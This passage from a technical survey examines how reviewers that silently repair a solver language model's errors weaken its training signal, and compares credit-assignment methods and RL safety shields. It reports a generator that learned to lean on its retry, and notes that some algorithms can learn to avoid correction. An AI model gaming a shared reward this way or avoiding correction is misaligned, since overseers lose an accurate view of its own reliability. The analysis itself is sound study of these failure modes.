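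| 220 | 40% | 59% | 0.4% | 0.40 | 75% | 47% |

First attempts improved while repair was weak. As repair became more effective, first attempts became worse than they had been before training, even though final accuracy kept rising. The same model trained alone on its own answers reached about 64% accuracy by the end of this period. Across model sizes and training stages, an average of 29.5% of the rewarded first attempts on mathematics were wrong.

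A factor of 0.40 should still reward better first attempts, so a weak signal alone does not explain the decline. The missing piece is that the generator can also influence r. With d constant, a small change in S is

dS = −(1 − d − r) · dp + p · dr.

A generator can therefore raise final accuracy by making more mistakes, if the mistakes become sufficiently easier to repair. That is roughly what happened. Each attempt was limited to 5,120 tokens, and at step 220 this limit had cut off 838 of the 849 wrong first attempts. Of the first attempts that finished, 98% were right. The generator had learned to finish when it was likely to be right and otherwise to rely on the retry, which is different from reasoning badly.

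That reliance still lowers the system's score when the retry is unavailable. At its best checkpoint, the system scored 75.2% with the evaluator and 40.0% when Zeng and colleagues accepted every first attempt. The model trained alone scored 66.6% with a single answer under the same length limit.

Shared reward may not be the only cause. Zeng and colleagues also tested a different system, in which three generators answer in parallel and a fourth role combines their answers. They rewarded each generator for its own answer, but the generators still ended up performing worse than the model trained alone. The researchers conclude that shared reward widens the gap late in training but does not create it. They did not run this control on the generator–evaluator system, and they trained each configuration only once.

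Liu and colleagues' system does not fill this gap. Its Solver improved when rewarded for its own answers, but the researchers did not test a version with shared reward. The Solver, Verifier and Corrector also use the same underlying model. Training it only on the Verifier's and Corrector's outputs raised the Solver's accuracy to 90.4%, compared with 89.5% for training only on the Solver's outputs, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the Solver's own reward alone.

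### When a weak signal becomes a problem

If the reviewer is permanent, cheap and reliable, a solver that is wrong 40% of the time may be acceptable. The solver and reviewer together are right 98% of the time, and effort spent improving the solver might be better spent elsewhere.

Removing the reviewer immediately lowers accuracy in the example from 98% to 60%. A developer might leave the reviewer out when reusing the solver in another product, or skip review to answer faster.

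A less drastic change is a shift to new inputs that the reviewer handles less well. If r falls from 95% to 60%, the failure rate rises from 2% to 16%. With a solver that errs only 10% of the time, the same fall would raise the failure rate from 0.5% to 4%. Past final scores would barely have distinguished the two systems, even though the fall in r adds four times as many failures in the first as in the second.

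The reviewer may also fail on the same cases as the solver, for instance because both models learned the same misconception. It would then repair few of those cases, even if its average repair rate is high. The unrepaired errors remain visible in the final result, so training can use them as a signal, but they may be too rare in the training data to have much influence.

Repair also costs money, which a reward based only on correctness leaves out. If each repair costs c, measured as a fraction of the value of a right result, the quantity to maximise is S − c · p. The incentive to reduce upstream errors then becomes 1 − d − r + c. In the example, a cost of 0.05 would double this incentive. The cost can be substantial. Zeng and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter system used about 7,600 tokens per problem to reach 75.2%, while the model trained alone reached 76.3% with about 3,600 tokens once it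 could write a longer answer.

### Why monitoring needs many more cases

Repair also hides changes in the solver from the people watching the dashboard. Suppose r is 95%, d is zero, and an update halves the solver's error rate from 20% to 10%. Final failures fall from 1% to 0.5%.

A standard approximation gives the number of cases needed before and after the update to detect a change between two failure rates, f₁ and f₂:

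n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · [f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)] / (f₁ − f₂)².

The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. In each period, n is about 4,700 for final results and about 200 for first-pass scores, where the rates are 20% and 10%. A team that grades 500 answers a week would need more than nine weeks of final results after the update, or a few days of first-pass scores.

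By the same numbers, the solver's error rate can double from 10% to 20% without anyone noticing for weeks. A change in the reviewer can also cancel out a change in the solver. If the solver's error rate halves from 20% to 10% while the reviewer's repair rate falls from 95% to 90%, the failure rate stays at 1%.

### Fine-tuning on repaired runs

In supervised fine-tuning, the effect of repair depends on whose text the log contains. Suppose developers train the solver on only the 980 successful runs from the example.

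If they store the final text, all 980 answers are right, but the reviewer produced 380 of them. The log is misleading if it attributes these to the solver. Anyone estimating the solver's accuracy from it would get 98% instead of 60%, and anyone looking for questions the solver gets wrong would miss most of them. The reviewer also saw the draft when it wrote its text. A sentence explaining why the draft's 30% is too high makes little sense as a reply to the original question, and the solver has no draft to refer to when it answers.

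If they instead store the solver's own text and mark it as a success, 380 of the 980 training examples are wrong. Selecting successful runs, which is supposed to remove wrong answers, removes only 20 of the 400. A solver that learned to reproduce the selected data exactly would still be wrong 38.8% of the time, down from 40%.

Repeating the procedure reduces errors slowly, because each round of sampling, selecting and retraining multiplies the odds of a wrong answer, p/(1 − p), by r/(1 − d), which is 0.95 here. Cutting the error rate from 40% to 20% would take about 19 rounds, even if the solver learned each dataset perfectly. Selecting on first-pass scores instead would remove every wrong answer in the first round. If developers built such a dataset from Zeng and colleagues' system at step 220, keeping the first attempt from every successful run, 47% of the examples would be wrong or unfinished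 answers.

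## Dividing credit between a model and its reviewer

Credit-assignment methods replace the shared reward with a separate number for each agent, meant to reflect its contribution. Most calculate this number by comparing the actual run with some alternative. When a reviewer has repaired the solver's wrong answer, whether the solver gets a clearer signal than the shared reward depends on which alternative is used.

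Adding one rate to the earlier example shows this. The solver is wrong 40% of the time, and the reviewer fixes 95% of the solver's errors and never spoils a right answer. Suppose the reviewer would be right 90% of the time if it saw the question but no draft. The final answer is then right with probability 0.90 without a draft, 0.95 with a wrong draft and 1 with a right draft. These rates are again illustrative.

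### Running the system without the solver

One comparison is with a run in which the solver contributes nothing. It goes back to *difference rewards*, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer described in 2001. As Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, explain, this method replaces one agent's action with a fixed default:

credit_i = R(a_i, a_−i) − R(c_i, a_−i).

Here a_i is the agent's action, c_i is the default, and a_−i stands for the other agents' actions. In a chain, the reviewer has to respond again, this time to the default. If the default is an empty draft, the solver's average credit is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 for a wrong draft and 1 − 0.90 = 0.10 for a right one. A different default would shift both figures equally, so the gap stays at 0.05, which equals 1 − d − r and is the same as under shared reward.

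*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (CCPO) applies this idea to language models. Agent i's credit is Δ_i = R_joint − R_¬i, where R_joint is the reward of the full run and R_¬i is the reward of a run without agent i. On the coat question, the reviewer turns "30%" into "28%", so R_joint is 1. If the reviewer would also have found 28% without a draft, the solver's credit is 0, the same as it would have earned for a correct draft. In any run that ends in a right answer, the credit is 1 − R_¬i whatever the draft contained. CCPO therefore removes the solver's unearned reward for a repaired answer but doesn't penalize it for the error. The averages of 0.05 and 0.10 differ only because the reviewer fails to fix 5% of wrong drafts.

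The credit is also noisy because the reviewer's solo attempt succeeds or fails partly by chance. The CCPO paper proves that subtracting the solo result leaves the expected update unchanged, and gives a condition under which it reduces variance compared with a shared reward that has no baseline. But GRPO already subtracts the group's average. In the example, the shared reward has a variance of 0.0196 around that average, and subtracting a separate solo attempt from each run adds another 0.09, which makes the gap of 0.05 harder to detect.

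In the paper's experiments, a Thinker writes reasoning and a second agent writes the final answer. With GRPO, CCPO beat shared reward on the MATH500 benchmark for all four models, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. Other results were mixed. On AMC 2023 competition problems, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 25% to 35%, while Qwen2.5 7B fell from 57.5% to 45%. For one model trained with GSPO, a related optimiser, CCPO scored 84.4% on MATH500 and shared reward scored 87.0%. Each figure comes from a single run, and CCPO used extra computation for the solo attempts, so the small gains are weak evidence.

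### Trying other drafts from the same point

COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, is a 2018 method that keeps the solver in the comparison and varies its action. In its general form, the credit is

A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − Σ_a′ π(a′ | h) · Q(h, a′),

where Q(h, a) is the expected final reward after action a in context h, and π gives the probability of each action the agent might have taken. In a chain, Q has to average over the reviewer's possible responses, since holding the reviewer's final text fixed would fix the reward too. The solver's average draft leads to success with probability 0.98, so a right draft earns +0.02 and a wrong one −0.03. The signs are now what one would want, but the gap is still 0.05.

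COMA sums over every possible action, which is impossible when an action is a whole text. Chen and colleagues' method, C3, samples a few alternatives instead. It returns the system to the point where the solver wrote its draft, has the solver write several new drafts, and lets the reviewer continue from each one several times. A draft's credit is its average final reward minus the average for the other drafts. The estimate is unbiased if the stored trace contains everything that affects the later steps, including tool outputs, memory and routing decisions, or if the system can redraw any random parts from the same distribution.

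Chen and colleagues tested C3 on a chain in which a Reasoner writes a plan and an Actor uses it to solve a mathematics problem. With four continuations per plan, C3's ranking of the plans correlated at 0.69 with a reference based on 16 fresh continuations. Two such references correlated with each other at 0.73. A learned critic, a model that predicts a plan's value without running it, reached only 0.29.

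Measuring a small effect more precisely does not make it larger, though. If the reviewer in the solver–reviewer example continued from a wrong draft four times, it would succeed all four times in 81% of cases (0.95⁴), and the wrong draft would tie with a right one. It would take about 76 continuations of the wrong draft to reduce the standard error of the estimated gap to half the gap.

Chen and colleagues' measurements show a similar problem. They split each plan's continuations into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the plans in the same order. The correlation between halves was 0.64 for the two-agent chain but 0.16 for a three-agent chain with an added Verifier that checks the answer. They attribute the differences between their systems mainly to a weaker signal rather than more noise. This is consistent with repair, although they did not test whether the Verifier's corrections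 caused the drop.

Over five runs, the two-agent chain trained with C3 reached 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% for a method that gives both agents one shared score per run. On the easier GSM8K problems, both methods reached 93.4%. These runs allowed only 512 tokens per response and had no Verifier, so they show that better credit assignment helps when the upstream message still affects the result.

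### Counting what the solver can do alone

The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, divides a group's total value among its members. For agent m in a group N, it is

φ_m = Σ_S [|S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|!] · [v(S ∪ {m}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every subgroup S that excludes m, and v is the value a subgroup achieves by itself. With two agents, the formula simplifies to the average of what the solver achieves alone and what it adds when the reviewer is already present.

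Without the reviewer, a wrong draft is worth 0 and a right draft is worth 1. With the reviewer, a wrong draft adds 0.05 and a right draft adds 0.10. The solver's Shapley credit is the average of these two values, which is (0 + 0.05)/2 = 0.025 for a wrong draft and (1 + 0.10)/2 = 0.55 for a right one. The gap of 0.525 is more than ten times the gap under shared reward, entirely because half of the credit comes from a comparison without the reviewer. The reviewer's credit is the rest of the system's expected success, or 0.925 after a wrong draft and 0.45 after a right one.

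Exact Shapley values require a result for every subgroup, and the number of subgroups doubles with each added agent. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents a cheaper method, SHARP, for systems in which a planner hands subtasks to workers. Despite its name, which refers to Shapley credit, SHARP gives each worker a leave-one-out credit: the final reward minus the reward with that worker masked out. It adds this to the shared reward and to a score for valid tool calls, with weights α, β and γ:

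reward_m = α · R + β · (R − R_¬m) + γ · R_tool.

The first two terms equal (α + β) · R − β · R_¬m, which is a rescaled shared reward minus a baseline. For the solver in the example, this formula would give right drafts only 0.05 · (α + β) more reward than wrong ones, because it includes no score for the solver alone.

The planner's credit is a constant times the average positive credit of its workers. This could reward a planning mistake that a worker repairs. If the run would have failed without that worker, the worker's credit is 1, and the planner receives part of it. The planner would receive no such credit for a plan so sound that the run would succeed without any single one of its workers.

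SHARP still improved its system, which averaged 32.56 on four question-answering and web-search benchmarks. The strongest competitor, which uses only a shared reward, averaged 30.81. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several reasoning steps, accuracy was 47.0% with neither planner nor worker credit, 47.6% with planner credit alone, 48.0% with worker credit alone and 50.8% with both. After training, removing a worker would have hurt the result in 12.96% of cases and helped in 4.40%. In the other 83% or so, removal would have changed nothing, so the contribution term was zero.

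### Grading each role on its own work

Liu and colleagues avoid these comparisons by giving each role in MarsRL its own grade. The Solver's grade depends only on its own solution, and the Corrector's only on the revised one. The Verifier earns a reward for correctly judging the solution it reads, whether by accepting a right one or flagging a wrong one. On the coat question, the Verifier and Corrector would both do well, while the Solver would be penalised for "30%" and its gap would be the full 1.

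The table gives the solver's average credit under each approach, using the rates from the example.

| Signal for the solver | Wrong draft | Right draft | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Removing the solver (difference rewards, CCPO) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Comparing drafts (COMA, C3) | −0.03 | +0.02 | 0.05 |
| Exact Shapley value | 0.025 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| Own grade (MarsRL) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

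Every method that includes the reviewer on both sides of its comparison has the same weak signal. Basing all or part of the score on the solver alone restores the signal.

Training with MarsRL raised the Solver's score on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, from 64.9% to 70.2%, and the full system's score from 63.3% to 73.8%. The trained Verifier and Corrector also raised the score of a Solver they had not trained with, DeepSeek V3.1-Think, from 86.2% to 91.2% on AIME 2025. These results don't isolate the effect of the reward design, because there is no shared-reward version for comparison. The selection of solutions shown to the Verifier in training was also weighted towards wrong ones, which improved results by itself.

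Because all three roles share one model, the Solver improved even when training used only the Verifier's and Corrector's outputs. Its average output also grew from 19,000 to 28,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model learned to reason at greater length while checking and correcting, and then did the same when solving.

Role grades require some way to judge the draft. When the draft has no reference answer, the agents could judge each other, and the reviewer at least sees the draft. The CCPO paper tests one such method, SEPO, in which both agents rate themselves and each other. A program still checks the final answer, which earns +1 or −1, and the ratings move each agent's reward by less than 0.2. A draft that the reviewer repaired would therefore still earn between 0.8 and 1.2, far more than a failure earns. SEPO matched shared reward on MATH500 with one model and beat it by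 1.4 points with another, again in single runs.

The published gains do not establish a ranking of these methods. Zhang dropped an earlier compilation of gains from the survey because base models, data and computing budgets differ too much between papers. Only four of the survey's 56 core methods published by July 2026 were designed mainly for multi-agent credit.

### Why contribution signals only reduce noise

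The gap of 0.05 repeats because subtracting a baseline that does not depend on an agent's own output leaves the agent's expected update unchanged. Ben-Gal and Tong call a training signal gradient-correct if its expected update equals the system gradient. The shared reward minus the reviewer's solo result and the shared reward minus the average for the question are both gradient-correct, so one can outperform the other only by having less noise.

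Some plausible rules fail this test. In Ben-Gal and Tong's router systems, a winner-take-all rule rewards only the agent whose answer the router picks. If two agents are both right and the router picks the first 80% of the time, the first receives an average reward of 0.8, although the system would do just as well without it. They prove that winner-take-all maximises each agent's own expected reward, and that its bias equals the reward the agent takes from its competitors.

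They also prove that when agents interact, no single number per agent can account for the value of every possible group. In the example, a correct draft is worth 1 when the solver works alone but adds only 0.10 when the reviewer is present. If contributions are measured by deleting agents, only the comparison that starts from the full system is guaranteed to be gradient-correct. This guarantee covers the 0.10 but not the 1, so it doesn't cover the Shapley value, which averages the two.

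These group results cover agents in a single layer, that is, agents that work in parallel without seeing each other's output. A solver followed by a reviewer forms two layers, so applying the results to the pair goes beyond the proofs. The basic rule about baselines still holds for each agent in a chain, but it helps less there. In a parallel layer, an agent's baseline can use the other agents' outputs, which removes much of the noise they cause. The reviewer's text depends on the solver's draft, so using that text in the solver's baseline could bias the solver's update. Leaving it out would keep the noise from the reviewer's luck, which causes 97% of the reward's variance in the example.

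Even in parallel systems, the benefit depends on how well each agent's contribution can be estimated. Ben-Gal and Tong trained agents based on Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and compared the average squared size of each signal's updates with that of shared reward. The ratio was 0.37 for exact contributions. For a practical estimate, it was 1.90 early in training and 15.4 at the end, because the estimate divides by the router's probability of picking each answer, and some of these probabilities became very small. A revised estimate without that division had a ratio of 0.73, but this rose to 1.92 with GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the advantage over shared reward depends on the training algorithm.

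Over seven runs with a team of three, accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points with shared reward and 3.3 points with the revised estimate, with no clear difference between them. In teams of nine, where each agent's shared reward also depends on the luck of eight others, a contribution signal beat shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons (p = 0.000075). At one of the higher learning rates, four of ten agents trained on shared reward ended more than five points below their starting accuracy, while none trained on the contribution signal did. The contribution signal did not clearly beat winner-take-all (p = 0.071) in this setup, where the nine agents did not interact and the router picked at random, which removes the bias of winner-take-all.

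### Free-riding and help that agents cannot see

An agent free-rides when it collects the team's reward while others do the work. Ben-Gal and Tong trace the underlying problem back to economic research on teams from the 1970s and 1980s. The CCPO paper argues that shared reward encourages free-riding, because a redundant agent still gets a positive update whenever the team succeeds. CCPO sets that agent's credit to zero.

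The evidence that CCPO changes behaviour is weak. After CCPO training, removing the Thinker lowered MATH500 accuracy by 1.4 to 4.6 points across three models, so the Thinker was contributing. The paper does not report the same test for agents trained with shared reward. That comparison would show whether the Thinker's contribution is due to CCPO.

Two kinds of free-riding also need different remedies. An agent may contribute too little because noise hides the benefit of its effort, and a less noisy contribution signal could correct that. An agent may also leave work to a partner because the system scores as well or better that way, as the generator that Zeng and colleagues trained did when it came to rely on its retry. Any gradient-correct signal permits such reliance because it follows the system's score.

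*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Malenfant and Richards, studies a related difficulty, in which agents benefit from help they cannot observe. Two agents act in a small grid world with one key and two locked doors. Each agent earns a small reward for opening its own door, and both earn a larger one if both doors open. To earn the larger reward, the first agent has to drop the key after using it. An agent that later finds the key cannot tell whether the other agent left it there.

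All nine learning algorithms the researchers tested, including COMA, ended with less joint success than an agent acting at random. COMA's agents almost stopped dropping the key. Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help the four algorithms tested with this information. When agents could also see their own last action, ordinary policy-gradient agents began to succeed far more often than chance, though unreliably, while COMA still failed. Correcting for how the joint reward changes as the agents learn made the policy-gradient agents' success more consistent.

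The help resembles silent repair, but the helper in the grid world has to learn to keep helping, whereas a solver has to learn to need less help. The agents were also small networks, not language models. Two results still carry over. COMA's comparison between actions did not make up for missing information, but a simple record of the agent's own actions helped a plainer algorithm.

### Mixing the first-pass score with the final reward

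A signal that restores the solver's own quality can differ from the system gradient. Improving the solver's answers conflicts with improving the final answers when the reviewer fixes some kinds of error more reliably than others. If the reviewer repaired every kind at the same rate, the difference would hardly matter, because fewer solver errors would always mean more correct final answers.

In the earlier case, the solver makes arithmetic slips on 36% of questions, which the reviewer always fixes, and misreads another 4%, which the reviewer fixes half the time. Suppose an update makes the solver use more of its limited answer for calculation and less for interpreting the question. Slips fall by two percentage points and misreadings rise by one. The solver's own accuracy rises from 60% to 61%, but the system's accuracy falls from 98% to 97.5%. A reward for the solver's own answer therefore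 encourages this change, while the shared reward discourages it.

A developer can combine the two:

reward = w · F + (1 − w) · R,

where F is the first-pass score, R is the final reward and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The gap between right and wrong drafts becomes w + (1 − w)(1 − d − r).

| Weight w | Gap, right minus wrong | Effect of the update above on the average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (shared reward) | 0.05 | −0.005 |
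| 0.1 | 0.145 | −0.0035 |
| 1/3 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | +0.0025 |
| 1 (own grade) | 1 | +0.01 |

A weight of 0.1 nearly triples the gap and still discourages the harmful update, but a weight above one third encourages it. The two-agent Shapley value is an equal mixture apart from a constant, so it has the same gap and would also favour a change that makes the reviewed system worse.

One principled choice of w is the share of the solver's future answers that will go out without review. If that share is 10%, the expected overall accuracy is 0.1 · F + 0.9 · R, which is what a weight of 0.1 optimises. A developer could get the same expected reward by skipping the reviewer in a random 10% of training runs and basing the reward on the final answer in every run.

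GRPO can cancel the effect of the intended weight. Suppose four of the eight drafts in a group are right and the reviewer fixes the other four. The right drafts earn a reward of 1 and the wrong ones earn 1 − w. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1 and −1 for any positive w, even 0.01. At the example's rates, about 83% of groups have both right and wrong drafts but only successful runs, and in all of these the solver trains as if only its own score counted. Leaving out the division, as some variants of GRPO do, preserves the intended weight. Skipping the reviewer at random also partly avoids the problem, because most groups of repaired runs then contain few unreviewed drafts.

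CCPO already uses a mixture, but for the downstream agent. Since removing that agent would leave no final answer, the method combines its result with the Thinker's message and its result without it:

reward = g · z_joint + (1 − g) · z_solo.

Both z terms are rewards that CCPO rescales using running averages. The weight g rises when the Thinker has recently been helpful and falls when it has not, so the downstream agent also trains to work alone. The experiments do not test this mixture separately from the rest of CCPO, nor do they apply it to the upstream agent, which is the one silent repair harms.

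## Learning when a safety filter replaces the action

A robot that learns by trial and error will sometimes choose an action that would break it, so engineers often add a filter that replaces any unsafe action the learner proposes with a safe one. Because the filter follows exactly specified rules, this is the best-studied formal case of silent repair.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, called such a filter a shield and showed how to compute one before training begins. The computation needs a safety rule, written in a formal language for describing what must hold over time, and a simplified model of how the environment can respond. It treats the problem as a game against the environment, in which an action is safe only if the learner can keep avoiding violations afterwards, whatever the environment does within the limits of the model.

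One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres. Its inlet valve lets in up to two litres a second when open and must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield therefore blocks any attempt to open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. If the learner proposes a safe action, the shield passes it on unchanged.

A shield can be placed before the learner, where it limits the learner's choices to safe actions, or after the learner, where it corrects the actions the learner proposes. Alshiekh and colleagues note that in the second arrangement the learner needs no information about the shield.

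### Punish the proposal or credit the replacement

Suppose a robot in a grid world stands just below a wall. It proposes moving north, into the wall. The shield moves it east instead, towards its goal, and the robot earns a reward of 1.

The learner can safely record that moving east earned 1, because that is what happened. Alshiekh and colleagues do this in every case. It is less obvious what to record for "north", and they give two options:

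- **Punish the proposal.** The learner assigns a negative reward to "north". It learns that the action is unsafe without ever hitting the wall.
- **Credit the proposal with the replacement's result.** The learner assigns the reward of 1 to "north", although the robot went east.

The second option is silent repair, which makes "north" and "east" look equally good to the learner. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe actions are then likely to be part of an optimal policy (the learner's rule for choosing actions), but write that this does no harm because the shield always maps them to safe ones. The learner never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay permanently.

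They require the shield to stay in place under the first option too. Punishment discourages unsafe proposals but does not guarantee that the final policy makes none, because the learner may have rarely or never encountered some dangerous situations.

Their experiments don't clearly favour punishment either. In one grid world, the robot had to visit two regions while avoiding a moving opponent. Some learners submitted a ranking of three actions, and the shield executed the first safe one. Only the learner that submitted rankings and received no penalties found the optimal path. The penalised learners settled on worse paths, as did the unpenalised learner that proposed a single action.

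### Four ways to record a replacement

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) sorted the possible records into four types, which they call learning tuples. Let s be the state, a the proposed action, b the action the filter executes, s′ the next state, r(s, b) the reward, and c a positive penalty.

The last column of the table below applies each type to the robot. Suppose the robot proposes north 40% of the time, east 40% and south 20%, and the filter replaces north with east. Suppose also that moving east earns 1, moving south earns 0, and the penalty is 0.5. Each advantage is the recorded reward minus the average of all recorded rewards.

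| Learning tuple | Record when the filter steps in | Advantage of "north" |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | (s, a, s′, r(s, b)) | +0.2 |
| Adaption penalty | (s, a, s′, r(s, b) − c) | −0.1 |
| Safe action | (s, b, s′, r(s, b)) | no entry |
| Both | the adaption penalty and safe action records | −0.21 |

The naive tuple makes the unsafe proposal more likely because the action that replaces it does better than average. A large enough adaption penalty makes the proposal less likely. With a penalty below one third, "north" would still have a positive advantage at first, but "east" would gain faster and eventually overtake it. The safe action tuple accurately records what happened in the world but omits what the learner proposed.

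The two options in Alshiekh and colleagues combine these types, because their learner always updates the executed action as well as the proposed one. Punishing the proposed action corresponds to "both", while crediting it combines the naive and safe action tuples.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the four on a simulated quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) that had to hold its position in a vertical plane despite random disturbances. They trained five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. Averaged over the algorithms, the adaption penalty gave the highest reward and the lowest intervention rate (the share of steps in which the filter changed the action). Its average reward was even higher than that of learners trained without a filter.

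The average does not show the large differences between algorithms. PPO, a policy-gradient method, is *on-policy*, meaning it learns from actions its current policy has just chosen. TD3 is *off-policy* and can learn from any recorded action, regardless of what chose it. The table shows the reward and the intervention rate after training, with the filter still replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones. Rewards closer to zero are better.

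| Learning tuple | PPO, continuous actions | PPO, discrete actions | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −0.39, 23% | −0.13, 2% | −0.19, 12% |
| Adaption penalty | −0.28, 10% | −0.11, 0% | −0.21, 13% |
| Safe action | −0.43, 86% | −0.42, 82% | −0.18, 7% |
| Both | −0.36, 41% | −0.38, 32% | −0.21, 6% |

The penalty helped PPO but made no real difference to TD3. The reward differences between the naive and penalty rows are not much larger than the reported standard deviations, which reach 0.16 for PPO, so the fall in interventions for continuous PPO is only suggestive.

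The safe action tuple affects PPO much more. After training, the filter still had to correct more than 80% of PPO's actions. Krasowski and colleagues attribute the harm to a mismatch, since PPO assumes that its own policy chose the recorded action. This mismatch can stop the grid robot from learning. Once the robot no longer proposes south, every record reads "east, reward 1", so all advantages are zero and it can keep proposing north indefinitely.

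The quality of the replacement should also matter. Under the naive tuple, an unsafe proposal looks bad only if its replacement earns less than the learner's own safe actions, so the learner should get a stronger corrective signal when the replacements are poor. Discrete PPO fits this pattern. The filter intervened in 2% of steps when the replacements were random and 41% when they came from a controller designed to keep the drone safe. TD3 does not fit the pattern. Its intervention rate was 12% with random replacements and 5% with the controller.

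Krasowski and colleagues recommend the adaption penalty where possible and the safe action tuple only for off-policy methods. They warn that a penalty may need careful tuning on other tasks and that a learner might exploit it.

### Telling the learner what the shield blocked

If a learner could learn from penalties to avoid every action the shield would block, developers could train with the shield and then remove it. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* with a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A snake wins by eating all its apples first or by making its opponent crash into it. At each crossing, the shield estimated the near-term risk of a collision and blocked the corridors that were too dangerous.

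An ordinary shield blocks a move without giving the learner any feedback. The researchers call a shield *informed* if it also sends a negative reward for every blocked move, here −100, the same as for losing a game. They tried a strict informed shield, which blocked any move with a collision risk above 1%, and a lenient one, which allowed risks of up to 50%.

They trained four agents by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each move. The rewards encouraged the snake to take risks by cutting off its opponent. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict shield.

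| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Ordinary shield | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, strict | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, lenient | 741 | 925 |

The four agents performed almost identically with the shield in place. When tested without it, the agent trained under the ordinary shield won 172 fewer games than the agent trained without a shield. A developer who looked only at the shielded results would not have seen this difference.

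The penalties only partly made up for the agent's lack of experience with crashes. The strict informed shield recovered 78 of the 172 lost wins (45%), and the lenient one recovered 43 (25%). Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty came too early for the agent to understand the danger. The shielded agent was penalized for a move that might lead to a crash several steps later, whereas the unshielded agent experienced the crash itself.

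The comparison covers one game, and the paper does not report how much the results vary between training runs. The safety ranking was the same when the researchers trained a more cautious agent on another map, though the strict informed shield closed more of the gap there. All the shielded agents earned more reward during training than the unshielded one, so the shield worked well at that stage. The researchers conclude that an agent trained with a shield also needs it afterwards.

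### Which action the update uses

Some learning algorithms treat replacements as part of their environment and adapt to them, while others learn as if every proposed action would be carried out. Langlois and Everitt explain this difference in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), using a formal model called a modified-action Markov decision process.

An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, rewards and a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. Langlois and Everitt add P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a is executed in state s when the learner's policy is π. They call the proposed policy π the virtual policy and the executed policy the empirical policy, and the two are the same when there is no filter.

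The model also covers modifications caused by a human overseer, a damaged motor or an error introduced when engineers compress a policy to fit small hardware. The modification may depend on the whole policy, not just the current proposal, for instance if a supervisor first tests the policy in a simulator.

Q-learning is the simplest case. It stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows action a in state s. After each step, it moves this estimate towards

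R + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where R is the reward just received and the maximum is over all actions a′ available in the next state. In Langlois and Everitt's version, the estimate that changes belongs to the executed action. If the filter moved the robot east, only the value of "east" changes. The maximum assumes that the learner can freely choose its next action, even one that the filter would replace. Nothing in the update depends on how often the filter steps in, so the learner ends up with the policy that would be best if no filter existed.

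A related algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of a single next action instead of the maximum. What it learns depends on which of the two policies chooses that action.

| Algorithm | Action whose value changes | Next action in the update | Response to replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Executed | The one with the highest value | Ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa | Executed | Drawn from the proposed policy | Ignores them |
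| Empirical Sarsa | Executed | The one executed next | Adapts to later ones, not the current one |
| Evolution strategies | None | None | Adapts to all of them |

Evolution strategies try variants of the whole policy and keep changes that raise the total reward, without storing action values. If a replacement changes the reward, it therefore affects which changes they keep. An algorithm that adapts to replacements can also learn to avoid correction when correction lowers its reward.

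Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in a small grid world where a bottle of whisky lies on a robot's path to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but many of the robot's later actions are then random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned to drink the whisky, as predicted, because they ignored its effect on later actions. Empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy learned to avoid it. Earlier researchers had suspected that the result depended on whether a method was on-policy or off-policy, but virtual Sarsa is on-policy and behaves like Q-learning, which is off-policy.

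The proof for Q-learning requires every action to be *executed* repeatedly in every state, and a strict shield breaks this condition. If the shield always replaces "north" below the wall, the value of "north" there never changes from its starting guess, and the theorem no longer guarantees that Q-learning will discover what happens when the robot hits the wall. An optimistic guess could make "north" look attractive for as long as training lasts. This is one reason the Snake agent trained under an ordinary shield did badly without it, although its neural network could also generalise from similar moves.

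Whether Q-learning adapts to the filter depends on which action is recorded, as well as on the algorithm itself. Langlois and Everitt point out that if Q-learning receives the action as it was before modification, the replacement becomes part of how the environment works, and Q-learning accounts for it. The naive tuple records this proposed action, so "north, reward 1" would teach Q-learning to adapt to the filter. Recording the executed action, "east, reward 1", would not teach it the filter's effect. Recording the proposed action works when the replacement depends only on the current state and what the policy proposes there, but not when it depends on the rest of the policy.

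### Where language-model training falls

By the same check, policy-gradient training of language models is one of the methods that adapt. In the coat example, the record is a naive tuple because the update applies to the proposed action, "30%", while the score is for the executed action, "28%".

Write R_rev(x, y) for the average final reward when the solver writes y in answer to prompt x and the reviewer then does its work. Without GRPO's rescaling, training follows the gradient of

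J(θ) = Σ_y πθ(y | x) · R_rev(x, y),

where the sum is over all texts the solver could write. The reviewer appears only inside the reward, as part of the environment. This is the same objective that evolution strategies pursue, namely the total reward with all replacements included. GRPO's rescaling does not change which action the update uses.

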